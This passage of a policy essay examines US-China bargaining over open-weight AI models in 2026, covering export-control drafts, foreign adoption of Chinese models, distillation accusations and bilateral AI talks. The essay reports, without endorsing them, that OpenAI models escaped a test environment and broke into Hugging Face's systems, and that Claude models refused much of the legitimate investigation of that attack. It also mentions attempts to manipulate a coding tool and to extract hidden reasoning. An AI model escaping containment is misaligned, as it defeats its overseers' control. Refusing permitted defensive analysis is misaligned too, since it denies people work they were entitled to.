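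DeepSeek's limits also depend on what other labs publish. If DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at hacking than any published one, it belongs at L2. If Moonshot or Meta then publishes a model that is better still, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval for that risk. This is reasonable from DeepSeek's point of view, because its own release would add little to a danger that already exists. But it means one careless lab could loosen DeepSeek's restrictions, and Beijing could do nothing about it if that lab were American.

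### How the United States treats published weights

American export rules generally leave out technology that anyone can freely obtain, and the government followed this principle when it first tried to control model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. Its threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure that China's ministries chose 21 months later. According to Caixin Global (2025), the rule covered models developed with American chips wherever the developer was, but exempted open models because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat.

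A Chinese lab that had trained a large closed model on American chips could have needed Washington's permission to sell the weights abroad, but not to publish them for free. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying.

The US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only because Anthropic still held the weights. This supports Mark MacCarthy's argument that the government's risk review should apply to open-weight models, since only a review before publication can prevent access to them.

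The American dispute in the summer of 2026 was mainly about Chinese weights. After K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese labs over distillation, according to the Trivium China Podcast. In a letter that July, nearly 200 American startups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. China's commerce ministry cited the letter approvingly in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry also said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

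The ministry is a party to the dispute, and the startups have an interest in free models. Still, the letter is good evidence that some American companies would lose something if Chinese labs stopped publishing. Washington can discourage Americans from using a Chinese model, but it can't stop Moonshot from releasing it. Sanctions might force an American website such as Hugging Face to remove the files, but Chinese websites could still offer them. American intelligence agencies would presumably keep their copies, so the startups would suffer most.

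Yuyuantantian defended the October draft by contrasting it with the diffusion rule and with an "alliance strategy" that it attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. This probably refers to Amodei's 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies that would keep advanced chips from its rivals and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, making openness a reward for joining. Chinese open-weight releases undercut this strategy because countries outside the coalition can download a strong model anyway.

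Amodei has since called for limits on development itself. Liu reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed a kind of speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors. This limit would apply before anyone decides whether to publish a model, so it would cover unreleased models, which export rules on published weights do not.

### Can Beijing now offer or withhold publication?

If the ministries adopt the draft as it stands, the Chinese government will have a clear legal means of stopping the release of a restricted model. In July, officials could only meet companies privately and pressure them. Under the new system, a lab would need a licence to publish a model above any of the thresholds, and the ministry could presumably replace automatic approval with individual review for some or all of these licences. Beijing could use this legal power to keep a promise to Washington, whether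 to go on approving releases or to refuse licences for dangerous models.

A government can use export licences to stop a company from publishing, but not to make it publish. Beijing could approve the release of Qwen4-Max, and Alibaba could still keep the weights private to protect its API revenue. To promise releases, the government would need a separate agreement with the labs, perhaps offering subsidies or computing power in return.

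Others read the draft as a minor administrative change. The ministry calls the revision routine and says companies can still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies. Yuyuantantian told labs they could carry on as usual, and two registered within a week. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan, who describes the catalogue as a way to keep order in technology exports and stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced items. On this view, MOFCOM gets a list of who is exporting what, and little else changes.

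This reading fits what has happened so far better than the idea of a new bargaining tool. Registration has not visibly delayed anyone, and an automatic licence that officials never refuse is hardly different from a notice. But the list does give officials advance warning of a release and a chance to telephone the company before the weights go online, while a call can still make a difference. The legal change could also matter later if a model frightened Beijing, because officials would not have to invent a system in a hurry, as the Commerce Department more or less did with Fable 5.

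Even then, a threat to refuse licences would have to be credible, and the labs' dependence on openness makes that difficult. American officials would also have trouble telling who had decided not to release a model. If DeepSeek does not publish its next flagship, it could be because of an order from MOFCOM, a decision by its own committee or a wish to earn more from hosting. Beijing can claim credit for restraint, or ask for something in return for ending it, only if the other side believes the government made the decision. The most convincing evidence would be a public refusal to license a release that the lab clearly wanted to make.

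## Does publishing weights strengthen or weaken a state's hand?

The bargaining example with O and C included only what each government gains from access to the other's models. People who think openness helps China mostly point to its effects on everyone else, such as foreign companies that build on Chinese models and developing countries that want AI they can afford.

### Users abroad

Luong warns that American companies could lose most of the world's users, and with them the ability to set technical standards, even if their best models stay ahead. Total downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face overtook those of American models in August 2025. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese, and developers uploaded new versions of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate of American ones.

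Estimates of Chinese models' share of downloads vary widely. Meinhardt and colleagues put it at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, while Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in 2026, put it at 41%. The figures cover different periods and may not count the same models. Downloads also do not measure use, since one company may download a model hundreds of times for automated tests while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

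Named users are better evidence. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. In testimony to a US House committee, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) mentions teams from Japan to Africa and the American company Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company needed a Chinese model to investigate. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Eighteen months earlier, the US Commerce Department had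 put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

It is harder to see how Beijing could use this kind of dependence. A supplier has power over a customer if it can cut the customer off, and nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy. Nvidia had made Hugging Face's version, so it did not come from Z.ai. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights suit Beijing at home because government offices, banks and the military can run a model offline, where no foreign provider can stop the service. A foreign ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines has the same protection against China.

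The best answer to this is that models become outdated. A bank that built its software on Qwen in 2025 will want a better model by 2027, and if Alibaba has stopped publishing weights by then, the bank will have to pay for the hosted version or switch to another developer's model. But switching seems fairly easy. Meta's Llama was the industry standard for open models until Qwen overtook it, and the Chinese labs that had built their first systems on Llama did not suffer much when Meta turned away from open weights.

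The United States has more direct power over customers of its hosted models, as the June order on Fable 5 showed. But each use of this power gives those customers another reason to prefer a downloaded model, so a government that uses it often will lose some of it.

Beijing may benefit most from American dependence on Chinese models, because it can gain from that without threatening anyone. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 the discussion in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models from certain countries or requiring labels that state a model's country of origin. The American startups that wrote to the government in July opposed this, and Brookings argued that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Sanctions on Moonshot or Z.ai would therefore hurt American companies that can complain to Congress. That could restrain Washington in a dispute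 about sanctions, but it gives no American lab a reason to show China an unreleased model.

### Standing with developing countries

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to narrow the AI gap between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that Beijing set up about a decade earlier, before Washington or anyone else had proposed an alternative. The new organisation mainly offers access to models, which its members already have.

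Cheung and Wang see this as an advantage over the bank, whose money takes years of paperwork to reach a project. But it also weakens China's bargaining position, because a country that quarrels with Beijing and leaves the organisation keeps every model it has downloaded, whereas a bank can refuse the next loan. China could still favour loyal members with things it can ration, such as computing power or engineers' time.

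According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators believe this diplomacy has already influenced Washington. They say the Trump administration asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference. (The number would match the 29 founders if China is one of them.) The dates don't support this explanation, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks in May, two months before the conference and before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April is a more likely cause, since it alarmed officials in both countries.

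Goodwill among developing countries could matter more in places where they have a vote, such as the United Nations or technical standards bodies, than in talks between only American and Chinese officials.

### Do rules travel with the models?

Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, makes a more ambitious claim for openness. Cheung and Wang quote a June 2026 article in which Zhang and Xu Lei predict that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang describes this as using technology to carry rules, and thinks it is more persuasive than exporting the rules alone.

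Open-weight releases do spread technical habits. Among developers of open models, DeepSeek's R1 popularized large mixtures of experts and helped popularize chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. Luong reports that both are now standard in leading models everywhere. But American labs adopted these techniques because they worked, and took on no obligation to China.

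Governance norms seem less likely to spread with the weights. Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, stores the weights in a number format that Nvidia designed for its own chips, which ties that version more closely to American hardware. The weights do carry a model's political slant, which CAISI found even in copies it ran locally. But a foreign government that dislikes the slant can try to train it out, and using a model without noticing its slant hardly amounts to accepting a Chinese rule.

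### Who can call whom secretive?

A state that has published its models' weights might be expected to reproach one that has not. China's commerce ministry came close to doing so on 9 September 2026, in a statement reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said that Chinese open-source models are available to companies everywhere, including American ones, and accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly in computing power and data. But the ministry was talking about companies, and it did not ask for access to anything in return.

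American officials make the same complaint about China. After talks with Chinese officials in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries needed to become less opaque and more transparent (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, had argued in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu wanted to know how Chinese developers work and where they have failed, which nobody can learn from a model's weights. Each side can therefore accuse the other of secrecy, especially as Chinese labs publish less about their safety testing than American labs do.

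Loke and Casper make a more modest case for openness in The Wire China. They think open-weight models are a good starting point for the two countries because researchers anywhere can check whether such a model meets a standard, without trusting the other government or building special facilities. They suggest a working group of technical and policy experts that could lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. Openness would make an agreement easier to reach, but it would help both countries equally, so it wouldn't strengthen either against the other.

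### What the publisher gives up

The argument that publication weakens a state's bargaining position follows from the bargaining example, in which C has no reason to bargain for access it already has. Few writers on Chinese AI put it in those terms, and the nearest are Chinese scholars who worry about security. Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned in May 2026 that neither developers nor regulators can see where modified copies go. Cheung and Wang report that Huang Li, in state-funded research, wants a list of models that labs may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. Both concerns imply that an opponent can use a published model.

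Publishing weights also makes it harder for Beijing to bluff. CAISI and UK AISI have measured the main Chinese models, so a Chinese negotiator can't exaggerate what those models do, but could still hint at a stronger, unreleased one.

A rival can also publicise a model's faults whenever it chooses, and the publicity can continue after the model is out of date. In June 2026, The Washington Times (2026) described a report on seven Chinese developers that gave the same figure for DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking as CAISI had nine months earlier. CAISI had tested R1-0528, which was a year old by the time of the report. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which is much more resistant to hijacking, in the same month as the report.

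Testers can find faults in hosted models too, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed, so withholding the weights would not have spared China this kind of publicity. Published weights also allow a defence against such findings, because outsiders can check them. A university in Brazil can download R1-0528 and repeat CAISI's test, whereas only a small group could check a similar accusation against Mythos Preview.

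### Small models and large ones

A country without large data centres could not offer Kimi K3 to millions of citizens, so the Zhipu engineer who thought that publication changes little had a fair point about flagships. But much of the foreign adoption involves small models. Luong found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a video-description model that ByteDance made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model. It has about 7 billion parameters, one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. ByteDance published it while withholding its Doubao models.

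China could therefore probably keep many of its foreign users even if its labs withheld their flagship models, as Alibaba has begun to do. Flagships do bring a lab fame, and they may lead some developers to try its small models. Still, a threat to stop publishing flagships would not much worry ordinary users of small models. Among governments, it might worry those that want to inspect the flagships.

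The engineer also pointed out that the United States has stronger models, but most other governments have none of their own, and in June even America's allies briefly lost access to Anthropic's best. For these governments, a Chinese flagship model with published weights could be the most capable one that no foreign government can switch off.

### Did Chinese labs build their models on American ones?

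American officials have a different reason to refuse China any credit. They say Chinese labs partly built their models by distilling American ones. Labs often distill their own models, training small ones on the answers of larger ones. DeepSeek did so with R1 and claimed that one of the resulting models could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini, so the technique can be powerful. The officials object that Chinese companies did this to American models in secret and against their owners' terms.

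OpenAI and Anthropic made such claims early in 2026. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of distillation on an "industrial scale" in a memorandum. Such campaigns involve millions of queries, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, so the department evidently cared what third countries thought of Chinese models.

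The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed accusations on 8 September, in a joint advisory on six companies. The table combines details from CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | What the agencies allege | When |
|---|---|---|
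| DeepSeek | Used versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to make training data for R1 and other models | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3 | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Extracted reasoning and coding ability | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |
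| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning data and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool | No date reported |

Besides fraudulent accounts and resellers, the agencies describe software that switched to another route when an American company blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because developers normally hide that reasoning and it is especially useful for training. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of data it obtained this way.

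Such specific claims probably draw on the American companies' own records, which outsiders can't examine. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Substantial distillation likely took place, but the agencies go further and call it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

Chan, a Brookings researcher who had testified in April, called the campaigns serious but thought that they could improve a model only to a limited extent and that they did not fully explain China's progress. Chan pointed to original Chinese work that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation needed to process long texts, which Z.ai and others have adopted.

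The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Because of the June order, customers could use that model for only about 19 days before Moonshot launched K3. Moonshot could have collected millions of answers in that time, but probably could have used them only in the last stage of K3's training. The other 17 models on the agencies' list may have contributed to earlier stages.

China rejected the accusations. In China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and "open cooperation". The commerce ministry called the charges groundless, though most of its argument in Xinhua defends distillation as a common and neutral technique. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese labs. CyberScoop points out that American labs are awkward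 accusers because writers, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

Even if the accusations are true, they do not reduce what the United States has gained from Chinese releases. CAISI can measure how well K3 attacks a computer network whether or not some of its training data came from Claude. If true, the accusations weaken any Chinese claim that access has gone only one way, since Chinese labs also took something valuable from American models. But the answers Moonshot collected for training would tell Chinese officials little about the dangers of Mythos Preview or of anything unreleased.

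Responsibility for companies' actions is also a problem for both governments. According to The Next Web, the advisory says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Washington will find it awkward to hold Beijing fully responsible for distillation that companies chose to do if it gives Beijing no credit for their decisions to release models.

### What came up in the talks of 2026

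Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI talks at their Beijing summit in May. American media reported three planned subjects for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government had confirmed the list when Loke and Casper wrote about it. If the list is accurate, published models came up as a danger to both countries.

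The first talks followed in New York on 20 September, between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Four days earlier, in a statement to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, Bessent had said, "We expect our discussions to cover both open and closed weight models". This is the clearest public sign that the difference between the two kinds of model was on the agenda, but Bessent did not say what about it would be discussed.

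The United States proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that later meetings could take up more sensitive matters such as distillation, according to Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced on 26 September that they would set up the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs beyond such steps.

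In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, but he was referring to relations in general. On AI, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the closest the published agenda came to unreleased models, and it concerned testing methods, which two governments can compare without running tests on each other's models.

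China's public summary did not list that subject. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

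The public record does not show that either government asked for access to the other's models at any of these meetings, or that China sought credit for its labs' openness. The request for Mythos in Singapore came from a think tank and went to a company. The commerce ministry's statement of 9 September mentions both China's open models and the coming dialogue, but doesn't connect them. Officials may have raised either subject in private, and the Chinese accounts of the September talks gave almost no detail.

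Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. This suggests that publishing weights had not given Beijing much leverage, which might have won it some American concession on chips or sanctions. The restrictions might have been harsher if fewer Americans used Chinese models, but there is no public evidence of this.

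The record gives only slightly more support to the view that publication has weakened China. Bessent's interest in testing models before release fits that view, since the US government can already download the released ones, but an American official would probably want the same from a rival that published nothing. An incident channel and human control of weapons would also make sense if no Chinese lab published its weights. The talks so far are consistent with publication having little effect on them, although a few meetings in six months are limited evidence.

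Published models could still become a bargaining issue if Washington asked Beijing to restrain them. After Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But his proposed remedy was for American labs to stay ahead, which requires nothing from China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.
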